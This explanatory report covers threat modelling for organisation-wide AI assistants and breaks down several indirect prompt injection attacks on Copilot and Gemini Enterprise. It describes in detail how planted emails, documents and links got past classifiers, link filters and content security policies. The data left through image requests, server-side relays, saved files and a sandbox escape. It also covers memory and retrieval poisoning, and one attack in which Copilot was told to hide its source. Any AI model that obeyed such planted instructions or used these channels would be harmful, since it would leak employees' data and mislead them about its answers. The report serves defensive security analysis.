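# Threat modelling for AI assistants that can read a whole organisation's data

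## What changes when an assistant can read the organisation's data?

An organisation-wide assistant is an AI program that answers an employee's questions using the organisation's mail, files, chats and calendars, as well as what the employee types. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini Enterprise are two examples. Both use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. The model itself contains nothing about a particular company's budget or last week's meeting, so when an employee asks a question, the assistant searches the company's stores and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Engineers call this step retrieval, and the combination of search and model retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The context is all the text the model receives for one answer: the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request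 and the retrieved passages.

A threat model is a structured account of what a security team wants to protect, from whom, through which entry points, and with which controls. It is short for a chatbot that sees only what its user types, but much longer for an assistant that can read the whole organisation's data. This is mainly because of untrusted content, which is text that someone outside the trusted group could have written or altered. An email from a stranger, a supplier's PDF or a comment in a shared file can now enter the same context as the company's confidential documents.

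### From a question to an answer

When an employee asks Copilot in Word to "summarise where Project X stands", Copilot looks for relevant material before the model receives anything. This step, which Microsoft calls grounding, uses Microsoft Graph, the layer through which Microsoft 365 services reach an organisation's mail, chats and documents.

The search uses a keyword index to find documents that contain the words "Project X" and a semantic index to find documents about the project that don't name it. The semantic index represents pieces of text as vectors (lists of numbers), arranged so that pieces with similar meanings are close together. In Microsoft's example, an employee looks for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". Microsoft Graph then ranks the candidates, partly by signals about the user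 and the people in their close network. A permission check excludes anything the employee isn't allowed to open.

Copilot now assembles the context, which for Project X might contain the minutes of a steering meeting, two status emails from the team, a slide with the budget, and a message from an outside contractor. It sends this to the model with the original request and receives a draft. It then queries the Graph and the index again for post-processing and returns the result to Word, where the employee sees a paragraph about Project X. If the task needs one, Copilot also returns a command for the application.

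The pipeline ranks text by relevance, so an email from a stranger that discusses Project X at length can rank highly. New text also becomes searchable quickly. Microsoft says the service indexes documents in a user's mailbox in near real time, and once a day it indexes new SharePoint files that two or more people can open. Administrators can remove individual SharePoint sites from the index, but they cannot turn semantic indexing off. Employees have a cruder control, a button named Work IQ, which Microsoft says lets them decide whether Copilot may use work data at all.

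Some assistants can act on a request as well as answer it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise concepts*, an employee can tell Gemini Enterprise to create a Google Calendar event or edit an issue in Jira, a system for tracking tasks, if an administrator has enabled actions. Microsoft says users must start or approve any Copilot action that could change content or send it out, such as sending an email.

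### Whose permissions apply

Copilot runs inside the company's Microsoft 365 environment and works with the rights of the person asking. It surfaces only material for which the user has, in Microsoft's words, "at least view permissions", so a project manager and a trainee who both ask about Project X may get different answers. Employees gain no new rights, but Copilot can search everything they could already open, including thousands of files they have never looked for and may not know exist. For example, it can find a salary list that a colleague once shared too widely.

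In Gemini Enterprise, an administrator connects the data sources, which may be Google's own (Drive, Gmail, Calendar) or other companies' (Jira, SharePoint, ServiceNow). The product arranges their contents in data stores, and the administrator attaches one or more of those stores to the app that employees search. Noma Security, which found a data leak in the product in 2025, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* that once an organisation has configured its sources, the system has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries".

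Noma was describing what the system can reach, not what each employee can see. Google also filters results by person. Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider* explains that Gemini Enterprise uses the company's identity provider (the service that verifies who is signing in) to determine whether the person searching has access to the documents in the results. Both products are therefore meant to show employees only what they are allowed to read, but they differ in how much that protection depends on someone having set it up correctly.

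In Gemini Enterprise, an administrator must choose whether a data source is access-controlled when creating its data store, and cannot change the setting afterwards. The product can query a source directly, which Google calls federation, or ingest it, which means copying its contents into an index that usually gives better search results. With ingested data, the product refreshes its record of group membership on a schedule, and Google Cloud offers intervals from 30 minutes to seven days. An employee who leaves the Project X group on Monday could therefore still find its documents through the assistant until the next refresh.

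Company data in Cloud Storage or BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, needs still more work. Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* requires the administrator to supply, inside the data itself, an access control list (ACL) of the people and groups allowed to read each document, and then to turn on enforcement. A thread on Google's developer forum, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, suggests what happens without these steps. A customer found that a test user with no rights to a BigQuery table could read all of it through Gemini Enterprise. Another participant explained that the product reads BigQuery through a service account, a software identity with its own rights. One forum thread is weak evidence, but the explanation is consistent with Google's instructions, which leave the administrator to build the per-person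 filter for such tables.

The two products differ less when Microsoft's customers use connectors to bring outside systems into Microsoft Graph, because those customers then also depend on how somebody configured the connection.

### The basic questions of threat modelling

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* defines threat modelling as a structured way to identify, assess and address risks before they turn into failures or attacks. A basic threat model lists what is worth protecting (the assets), who might want to steal or damage it and what they are able to do (the adversaries), where they can get something into the system (the entry points), and where data crosses from a less trusted area into a more trusted one (the trust boundaries). A company's login page and the server that receives its mail both sit on trust boundaries.

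Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with the assets rather than a list of known attacks. For AI systems, the assets include some that a database administrator might leave out, such as the integrity of the instructions the model receives, the integrity of the actions it triggers, and users' trust in its answers. It also recommends deciding early which actions the system should never take.

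AI systems differ most from older software in their trust boundaries. If someone types "delete all accounts" into the comment box of a well-built web form, the program stores the sentence as data and does not act on it. An LLM receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text as one stream, and it may act on either. Microsoft therefore treats the assembly of the prompt as "a first-class security boundary" that deserves the same scrutiny as the login page.

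### A chatbot that sees only its user's prompt

For a plain chatbot with no access to company data, the assets are the vendor's hidden instructions, the vendor's limits on what the chatbot will produce, and whatever the user has pasted in. The only entry point is the prompt box, and the likely adversary is the person typing into it.

A misbehaving user can attack a chatbot through direct prompt injection, typing instructions meant to override the developer's. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a data leak in Copilot, lists two main aims from earlier research: hijacking the model's task and making it reveal its hidden instructions. Either can embarrass the vendor, but for an employer whose staff use the chatbot, the damage is mostly limited to what appears on that user's own screen. The employer has more reason to worry that someone will paste in a confidential document.

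Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a model that takes one input and returns one output needs only input and output filters. This overstates how well filters work, since people regularly get around them. But Chu is right that there are two places to watch. The person who supplies the text is also the person who reads the result.

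### An assistant that reads everyone's text

When the same model can search the company's data, the assets become everything the asking employee can open, plus any calendar entries, tickets or other records the assistant can change. The adversary no longer needs an account. In Reddy and Gujral's threat model for Copilot, the attacker has no insider access and cannot query the assistant, but can email an employee. That employee occasionally uses Copilot for ordinary tasks, such as summarising recent mail. Nearly every company that has bought such an assistant meets these assumptions.

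In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant will later read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own request sends the hidden text to the model.

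*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat assistant and other systems. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

Greshake and colleagues also distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text somewhere and waits for a search to pick it up, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for instance by email. An organisation-wide assistant is open to both through every source its search covers, including mailboxes, shared documents, calendar invitations and anything else the connectors bring in. The attacker could be a disgruntled colleague, or a guest from a partner company, with access to a shared folder.

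Planted instructions work because, as David C explains, an LLM makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. It only ever predicts the next token, a small piece of text. With the plain chatbot, a security team could draw the trust boundary around the prompt box. Here the boundary falls within the context, between the budget slide and the contractor's email, and the basic pipeline has no ordinary software to enforce it.

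### The confused deputy

Security engineers have called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" since long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. UT Austin's lecture slides on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain the mechanism. The compiler could update the system's billing file, but ordinary users could not. Users could, however, choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging notes. When a user named the billing file, the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

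Every check in that story worked as designed, but the system checked the compiler's rights even though it was the user who had asked to write to that file. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that somebody else can trick into using its legitimate rights.

An assistant can end up in the same position. The outsider has no right to read the Project X budget, but the employee does, and the assistant runs with the employee's rights. If the outsider's email contains an instruction to fetch the budget and the model follows it, the permission check passes because it tests only whether the employee may read the file, not where the request came from.

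Microsoft presents limiting the assistant to the user's permissions as a form of containment, because a prompt injection attacker can reach only what the user can reach. This is correct, and much safer than letting the assistant read the whole company's data. How much it helps depends on who receives the attacker's email. A trainee may have access to very little, while a finance director may have access to most of what an attacker would want.

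David C argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy such as the compiler, for example by making it use the caller's rights when it opens a file the caller has named. He argues that LLMs are "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot remove the flaw. The compiler received the file name in a separate field, to which a programmer could attach a rule, whereas an LLM receives the request and the planted instruction as sentences in the same context.

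### The two threat models side by side

| | Chatbot that sees only the prompt | Organisation-wide assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input | The user | The user, colleagues, guests, and any outsider who can send an email or get a document into a connected store |
| What an attack can reach | What the user typed or pasted, and the vendor's hidden instructions | Whatever the asking employee can open through the assistant, including data that faulty access settings expose |
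| Where output can go | The user's screen | The user's screen, outside servers that links or images in the answer point to, and any records or messages the assistant can create |
| Who has to make a mistake | Usually the user | Possibly nobody |

The chatbot column describes a simple case. Many chatbots now search the web or read uploaded files, which exposes them to some of the risks in the other column, though they can usually reach less company data.

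Displaying an answer is mostly harmless for a plain chatbot, but it can leak data when the assistant has access to the organisation's data. The application that displays the answer may also load an image from an outside server, and the address it requests can contain some of that data. An exfiltration channel is any route by which data can leave the organisation, such as a link, an image request, an email or a network call from running code.

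Older habits of defence are least suited to the last row of the table. A conventional phishing email fails if the recipient ignores it, but instructions planted in an email can work even if the recipient never opens it, as long as the assistant retrieves the email while answering another question. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs no mistake by the victim, and one-click if the victim has to follow a single link. EchoLeak, which targeted Copilot, and the attack Noma Security found on Gemini Enterprise were both zero-click. In each, the employee only had to ask the assistant an ordinary work question.

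## How does an outsider's email become a data leak?

The easiest example to follow is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs, the research team at the start-up Aim Security, found in January 2025. By sending one email to an employee, an outsider could make Copilot pick confidential details out of that employee's mail and files and send them to a server the outsider controlled. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of software flaws. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

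Microsoft had protected Copilot with a classifier that screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that blocked content from unapproved addresses. Each would have stopped a cruder attack, but Aim's researchers found a way round all three.

### What the attacker starts with

The attacker can do nothing except send the employee an email. Reddy and Gujral assume that the email is plain text with no malware attached, so the company's mail filters deliver it like any other message. The attacker does not need to know which files the company keeps, because the instruction planted in the email can refer to whatever sensitive material is in the assistant's context.

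However, the attacker could not see the answer, because Copilot displayed it to the employee and at the time could not send email on its own. The attack therefore had to get the model to pick out confidential data and then move that data from the employee's screen to an outside server, and blocking either step would have prevented the leak.

### The email arrives

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attempt", or XPIA. Its XPIA classifier reads text on its way to the model and estimates whether it contains such an attempt. According to Reddy and Gujral, a blunt order to ignore previous instructions would have triggered the classifier. Aim's researchers wrote their email as a request to the employee in ordinary business language, and the classifier let it through.

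A classifier stops an attack only with some probability. It classifies a message by its wording, which the attacker chooses. Office workers also send many legitimate emails asking someone to gather documents, and a classifier strict enough to catch every disguised instruction would block many of them.

Reddy and Gujral argue for a firmer control, under which Copilot would never combine email from external senders with internal documents and the employee's request in one run of text. They say Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Such restrictions make Copilot less useful to anyone who works with outsiders, since the latest news on Project X may well be in the contractor's email.

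### An ordinary question retrieves it

The email has no effect until the employee asks a question it seems to answer. Suppose she asks where Project X stands. The outsider's email mentions Project X, so the search returns it along with the steering minutes and the budget slide.

The defence at this stage is the permission check. The email passes because the employee is allowed to read her own mail. As in Hardy's story of the compiler, the check does not cover whose instructions the program is following.

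Reddy and Gujral classify this step as a breach of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. The label fits only loosely, because the email concerned the project and Copilot may have had good reason to read it, though not to follow its instructions.

### Private data joins it in the context

The context now contains the employee's question, the minutes, the budget slide and the outsider's email. Whether the attack continues depends on how the model responds to the text.

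*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened next and suggested that other RAG-based chatbots and agents might have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2025) paraphrased the term as manipulating a model into leaking information beyond its intended context, while Reddy and Gujral describe an assistant tricked into violating its own trust boundary. More exactly, a scope violation occurs when text from someone with few rights steers what the model does with data that this person has no right to see.

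The email and the budget can be in the same context without a violation. If Copilot tells the employee that the contractor wants another week and that 40% of the budget remains, it has used both passages as information, as she wanted. The violation begins when a sentence in the email causes the budget figure to go somewhere she never asked for it to go. Someone who inspected either passage alone would probably miss this, because the email looks like business correspondence and the budget is genuine.

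Ravia presented this as a new technique. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". His blog note, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, takes its title from Ravia's post. In the earlier attacks, planted instructions made a model put private data into the address of a link, and the data leaked when somebody clicked it. Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way for data to get out.

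Willison is right about the mechanism, which is another case of the confused deputy. EchoLeak removed the need for a click, and Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported it in Fortune as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. For a security team, the trifecta is more practical than the confused deputy because the team can check a product for each of its three conditions. An organisation-wide assistant that reads outside mail meets two of them by design, since it has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content, so the team only needs to check whether it can send data out.

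### The data leaves through a permitted channel

A server usually logs every address requested from it. If an attacker can get Copilot to write an address that includes the budget figure, and get some program to request it, the attacker can read the figure in the log.

Copilot's link filter should have prevented this. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The filter removed outside links written in the usual Markdown style but missed those written in a less common one, which the application still displayed as working links. A filter that ran after the application had interpreted the Markdown would not have had this gap. At this point, the attack still needed the employee to click the link.

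Aim's researchers removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image, which browsers load automatically. However, the browser blocked the image because the attacker's server was not on Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a page may load content.

The list did include Microsoft's own services. Reddy and Gujral explain that one of them, a Teams service that fetches web page previews, would retrieve an outside address on request. So the browser contacted only Microsoft, as the policy required, and Microsoft's server then contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address. Getting a trusted server to make a request on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and here it made the Teams service a second confused deputy.

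The policy controlled which servers the browser could contact but not which servers those servers would contact in turn. It would have stopped the leak if every approved service had refused to fetch arbitrary outside addresses. That is hard to ensure at a company with as many services as Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral note in their timeline of the research that Aim's team had also explored a fetch through SharePoint before choosing Teams.

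The employee saw an answer to her question and, at most, what looked like a broken image. The planted text also included an instruction not to refer to the email, so Copilot's answer did not mention it.

### Four months to a repair

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first partial repairs to April and the full fix to May. Genevois Informatique's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the public CVE record, shows a severity of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is high partly because the attacker didn't need an account or any action by the victim.

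Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to rush to patch thousands of computers. But this also meant that they used a vulnerable assistant for about four months without knowing it, and could not have sped up the fix if they had known.

### GeminiJack: the same attack on another vendor's product

In December 2025, six months after EchoLeak became public, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, the Gemini Enterprise flaw. The attack had the same stages as EchoLeak. An outsider planted text, an employee's routine search retrieved it, the model put what it had found into the address of an image, and the browser requested the image.

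The main difference with GeminiJack was that the attacker could deliver the text in a shared Google document or a calendar invitation, as well as in an email. A team that relies on its mail filter to keep hostile text away from the assistant would miss a shared document, because the document doesn't have to pass through that filter.

The potential loss also varied more from customer to customer, since one company might have connected only a few Drive folders and another its mail, calendars and ticket system.

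Google and Microsoft built their assistants separately, with different models and code. The gap in Microsoft's link filter and its choice of approved addresses therefore can't alone explain why the sequence in EchoLeak also occurred at Google. The shared cause is the design, in which outside text and private data enter the same context and the application then displays the result in a browser.

### SearchLeak: the instruction arrives in a link

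*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Varonis developed against the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack could reach emails, meeting details, organisational files and the one-time codes that many services email to confirm a login. An attacker who already has an employee's password for another service may need only that code to get in.

SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes how SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) combined three weaknesses to steal data after one click. When the victim clicked a specially made link, text in the link became a request to Copilot to search for particular data. The browser then acted on the attacker's image instruction while Copilot's answer was still appearing, because of a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two operations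 happens first. The image request went to Bing's search-by-image feature, which Microsoft's content security policy allowed, and Bing fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

The data left much as it did in EchoLeak, but through Bing instead of Teams. TechRadar quotes the researchers as saying that "Bing becomes an unwitting exfiltration proxy". The attacker did not have to plant anything in the company's mail or files, because the instruction reached Copilot through the same route as a question the employee had typed herself. Keeping external email apart from internal documents, the control that Reddy and Gujral recommend for EchoLeak, would therefore have made no difference. Copilot failed to separate the user's own requests from those a link submitted in the user's name. It could have separated them by showing the employee the request and waiting for her to confirm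 it.

According to The Next Web, Taler had earlier disclosed Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot that followed the same pattern as SearchLeak; Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. SearchLeak then worked on the enterprise version despite that version's additional guardrails.

Reports of SearchLeak's severity conflict. TechRadar gives a rating of 10 out of 10, but The Next Web found a CVSS score of 6.5 in both the US National Vulnerability Database and Microsoft's record, although Microsoft also labels the flaw "critical". The lower score is better supported, and The Next Web attributes it to the click that the attack requires. A team that ranks flaws by score alone would put SearchLeak far below EchoLeak, although an attacker could steal much the same data with either.

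### ReLeak: three more ways out

Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*, published on 3 December 2026 by the network security company Cato Networks. Cato's team is the former Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak, according to Antipov (2026) in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian-language report on the findings. Microsoft had changed its defences since EchoLeak, but Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task.

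All three attacks begin like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieves while handling a legitimate request. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the email can remain unread and that the victim approves no permissions. The attacks differ in how the data gets out.

In the CVE-2026-124115 chain, Copilot puts the data into an image's address, the browser loads the image automatically, and Bing forwards the request to the attacker's server. Antipov points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel. SearchLeak's instruction came in a link that the user had to click, whereas this chain's instruction comes by email and needs no click.

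The chain numbered CVE-2026-124132 uses the Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents that Copilot can create. Microsoft's servers save these documents to OneDrive or SharePoint, then process them in the background. In Cato's tests, this processing sent out confidential data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A content security policy cannot stop these requests because it governs what a browser may load, and the requests come from Microsoft's servers.

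CVE-2026-78501 is a flaw in Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs, for example to total figures in a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything else, and Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic goes in or out. Cato's researchers broke that isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Antipov gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4, and says the public scores for the other two are unconfirmed. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

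The sandbox failure is the most uncomfortable of the three findings. The XPIA classifier was always probabilistic, but network isolation is supposed to be deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces it whatever the model outputs. A deterministic control is still the right choice here, but it has to be implemented correctly. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) advises software developers to note that a documented block on outbound traffic did not hold. A security team should likewise record such a guarantee as the vendor's claim until someone has tested it.

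Two of the three exits depended on features that do more than answer questions. Creating files and running code each give Copilot another way to cause a network request. When a vendor adds such a feature, the customer needs to add it to their threat model, even if they have connected no new data.

### The cases side by side

| | EchoLeak | GeminiJack | SearchLeak | ReLeak (three chains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
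| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Entry point | Email | Shared document, calendar invitation or email | Text inside a link | Email |
| Clicks needed | None | None | One | None |
| Data in reach | Mail and files the victim can open | Sources the administrator has connected | Mail, login codes, meeting details, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Work data within the victim's permissions |
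| Exfiltration channel | Image request, relayed by a Teams service | Image request | Image request, relayed by Bing | Image request relayed by Bing; background processing of a saved file; code that escaped network isolation |
| Reported | January 2025 | 2025 | By June 2026 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | By December 2025 | Early June 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
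| Known exploitation | None | None reported | None at disclosure | None known to Cato |

Antipov lists the ReLeak fixes in order of release but doesn't match them to the individual chains, so the repair times can only be given as ranges. Microsoft released the first fix between 28 and 50 days after receiving the report, and the other two took between 83 and 109 days. EchoLeak took about four months to fix and Reprompt about five. Customers should therefore expect a flaw of this kind to stay open for months after its discovery. How long each flaw existed before anyone found it is unknown.

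### Has anyone used these attacks?

No account of these four cases reports a confirmed attack on a real organisation. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the public CVE record lists its exploitation as "none". WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of active exploitation when Varonis disclosed SearchLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers on the day it published ReLeak. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but this is accurate only in that Copilot is a real product. The paper notes no evidence of exploitation in the wild.

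These statements are less reassuring than they may sound, because a victim would have trouble noticing such an attack. Nexo Causal suggests that an investigator examine the external emails received in the period, any assistant answers containing image addresses, the browser's requests to outside domains, and the log of Copilot's searches in mailboxes and files. The investigator would then try to match one email to one question and one outgoing request.

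In most of these attacks on Copilot, the final step, which sends the data out, would be hard to detect. With EchoLeak, the victim's browser contacted a Teams address, and with SearchLeak and the first ReLeak chain it contacted Bing. Both look like ordinary Microsoft traffic on a company's network. With the saved files, the request came from Microsoft's servers and never touched the company's network. A company that finds nothing in its own logs therefore has only weak evidence that no data leaked, and Microsoft is in a much better position to check.

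Aim, Noma, Varonis and Cato, which publicised these attacks, are all security companies with something to sell, so they have good reason to choose alarming names and emphasise the worst outcome. Aim also gave Fortune its story in advance. A demonstration has to succeed only once, in an environment the researchers control, so it does not show how often a planted email would be retrieved in a busy mailbox, or how often the model would then follow its instructions.

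But the flaws were real. Microsoft has good reason to dispute weak claims about its product, yet it published EchoLeak's CVE record itself, marked the report as confirmed and fixed the flaw. It also patched SearchLeak and all three ReLeak chains. The public evidence for ReLeak is thinner, since the press coverage repeats Cato's findings, and AIAIAI.FYI labels the story as credible but not yet independently confirmed.

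Researchers keep finding other leaks in the same product. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records another Copilot flaw from January 2026 with a score of 9.3 and no known exploitation. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is an advisory for another, from May. The summary of the January flaw lists faulty input checking but includes no information on whether planted instructions played any part, so it would be wrong to count every Copilot leak as a prompt injection.

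The attack keeps working, which is the better reason to take the threat seriously before there is a known victim. About a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the same small team reported three new versions of it. Finding new versions has probably become easier too. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that generated test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Criminals can buy or build similar agents, and they have no reason to tell Microsoft what they find.

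## What else can planted content do?

The attacks on Copilot and Gemini Enterprise described so far stole data, which security engineers call a loss of confidentiality. They also try to protect integrity, meaning that information is correct and nobody has altered it without permission, and availability, meaning that people can get information when they need it. Planted text threatens both. An attacker can use it to make the assistant give a wrong answer, to leave an instruction that still affects conversations weeks later, or to have the assistant change files, send messages and run code. A wrong answer harms the company without any data leaving it, so closing every exfiltration channel would not prevent it.

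### How a few documents can change an answer

Suppose an employee asks the assistant for a supplier's bank details before paying an invoice. The company may have a million documents, but the search gives the model only a few passages. An attacker who wants to change the answer therefore needs to dominate only those passages.

A few planted texts can make an assistant give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a wrong answer to each question, wrote five texts to support it, and added them to a collection of millions. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and had to lead the model to the wrong answer once it was in the context. The system gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. In the main tests it retrieved five passages per question, so all five could be planted texts.

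A plausible false statement in the texts was enough, even without an instruction. This makes detection harder for defenders, because a classifier that looks for planted instructions will find none in a memo with a false claim that a supplier has changed its account number.

The 90% figure probably overstates the risk for most questions at a real company. It comes from public question sets, and *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that published attacks became much less effective on expanded versions of such sets. A company's travel policy may appear in fifty documents, which would all compete with the planted ones, but the supplier's bank details may appear in only one email, which makes them a much easier target.

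RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), at the University of Texas at Austin, tried the idea on Copilot itself in *ConfusedPilot*, named after the confused deputy. Their attacker could save a document where Copilot would find it, as many junior employees can. The document contained a false claim, for example about sales, and an instruction to prefer the document to other sources. Copilot then repeated the claim. Because this was a demonstration on a commercial product, there is no success rate to compare with the 90%.

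Similar attacks still worked in 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid instructions in a Word document that made Copilot halve the financial figures in a report it was drafting. He also found that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times in a daily summary, or report that the company was under cyberattack. Microsoft's fix for the Outlook flaws (CVE-2026-55145) works only if the customer has switched on a label for external senders in the Exchange Online mail service. iTnews gives no success rates for these attacks either.

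All of these are failures of integrity. They can become failures of availability if the planted text keeps the genuine policy out of the answer, because the employee then has no sign that a correct version exists.

The defender's best evidence is the list of sources the assistant cites. If an answer about bank details relies on three similar documents, all saved last week by the same person, the defender has good reason to phone the supplier. The halved figures would be harder to catch this way, because the figures in the source documents were correct. Someone would have to compare the finished report with those sources. Network monitoring wouldn't help in either case, since no data leaves the company.

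### Why deleting the document may not be enough

Deleting a planted document may not immediately stop the assistant from using its contents. Search systems keep copies of text in indexes and caches (temporary stores that speed up repeated requests), and these can lag behind the original files. ConfusedPilot describes an attack that used such a cache to obtain information from a document after its deletion. This is also a confidentiality problem, since a document deleted because it was too sensitive may remain accessible for a while.

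Copies made by people last longer. An employee may have attached the document to an email or saved it in another folder, and the search will treat each copy as a separate source. Summaries are even harder to trace. If a manager asks the assistant for an approval limit and pastes the wrong answer into meeting minutes, the error now appears under a trusted author's name with a new date. The assistant may then cite the minutes as evidence to the next employee who asks.

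A full clean-up therefore has to cover the answers the assistant gave while the document was available, and anything people wrote using those answers. Few companies keep the records needed to do this completely.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants now have a long-term memory, a store of facts and preferences that the product adds to the context of later conversations. It might record that an employee likes short answers or works on Project X. A planted instruction normally affects the conversation in which the assistant retrieves it. If the instruction gets into memory, it also affects later conversations, even those in which the assistant doesn't retrieve the original document.

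In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an attack he demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a document, the document could add false memories or delete genuine ones. In one version, Copilot gave a normal summary and saved the attacker's text only after the user had answered a harmless follow-up question, which made the change look like something the user had wanted.

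Rehberger then combined the false memory with a separate leak, in which Copilot displayed a web page preview and the browser fetched a font from his server. Whenever the user later pasted a password into Copilot, the stored instruction made Copilot put the password in the font's address. Microsoft fixed the memory flaws in December 2025 and the preview leak in March 2026, under CVE-2026-24299. A false memory damages integrity, and this one also broke confidentiality repeatedly after a single mistake by the assistant.

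The assistant had no boundary between reading a document and changing the user's settings. Rehberger suggests that an assistant should get the user's agreement before saving a memory, unless the user's own message clearly asked for it. This would interrupt the user only when the assistant tries to save something.

Chu's survey of attacks on AI agents includes MINJA, a 2025 study in which attackers used only ordinary queries to inject false memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That figure counts successful injections and is little guide to how much harm the false memories did afterwards. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks spread over several sessions, so customers have no standard way to compare how well assistants resist them.

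Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants as a form of advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding about 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, in links sent by email. Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools marketed as a way to get a brand into assistants' memories.

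Microsoft says the effectiveness of these attempts varied by assistant and over time. They are still better evidence of real-world interest than a researcher's demonstration, because legitimate businesses were using the technique on ordinary readers. A finance director who once clicked such a button might later ask the assistant to compare suppliers and have no reason to connect the comparison with the click.

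### CoSnitch, and which Copilot it affected

Varonis, which also reported SearchLeak, published another attack involving memory on 18 August. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Microsoft Copilot. As in SearchLeak, a specially made link could submit a request automatically. Copilot could then collect data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive and send it out by fetching a web address that contained the data. Separately, a hostile web page could write instructions into Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page.

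The researchers discovered the automatic link by asking Copilot why such a link would be impossible. When Copilot explained the safeguards, it revealed an undocumented setting that still worked. A vendor can't rely on a setting staying secret if its assistant may describe it.

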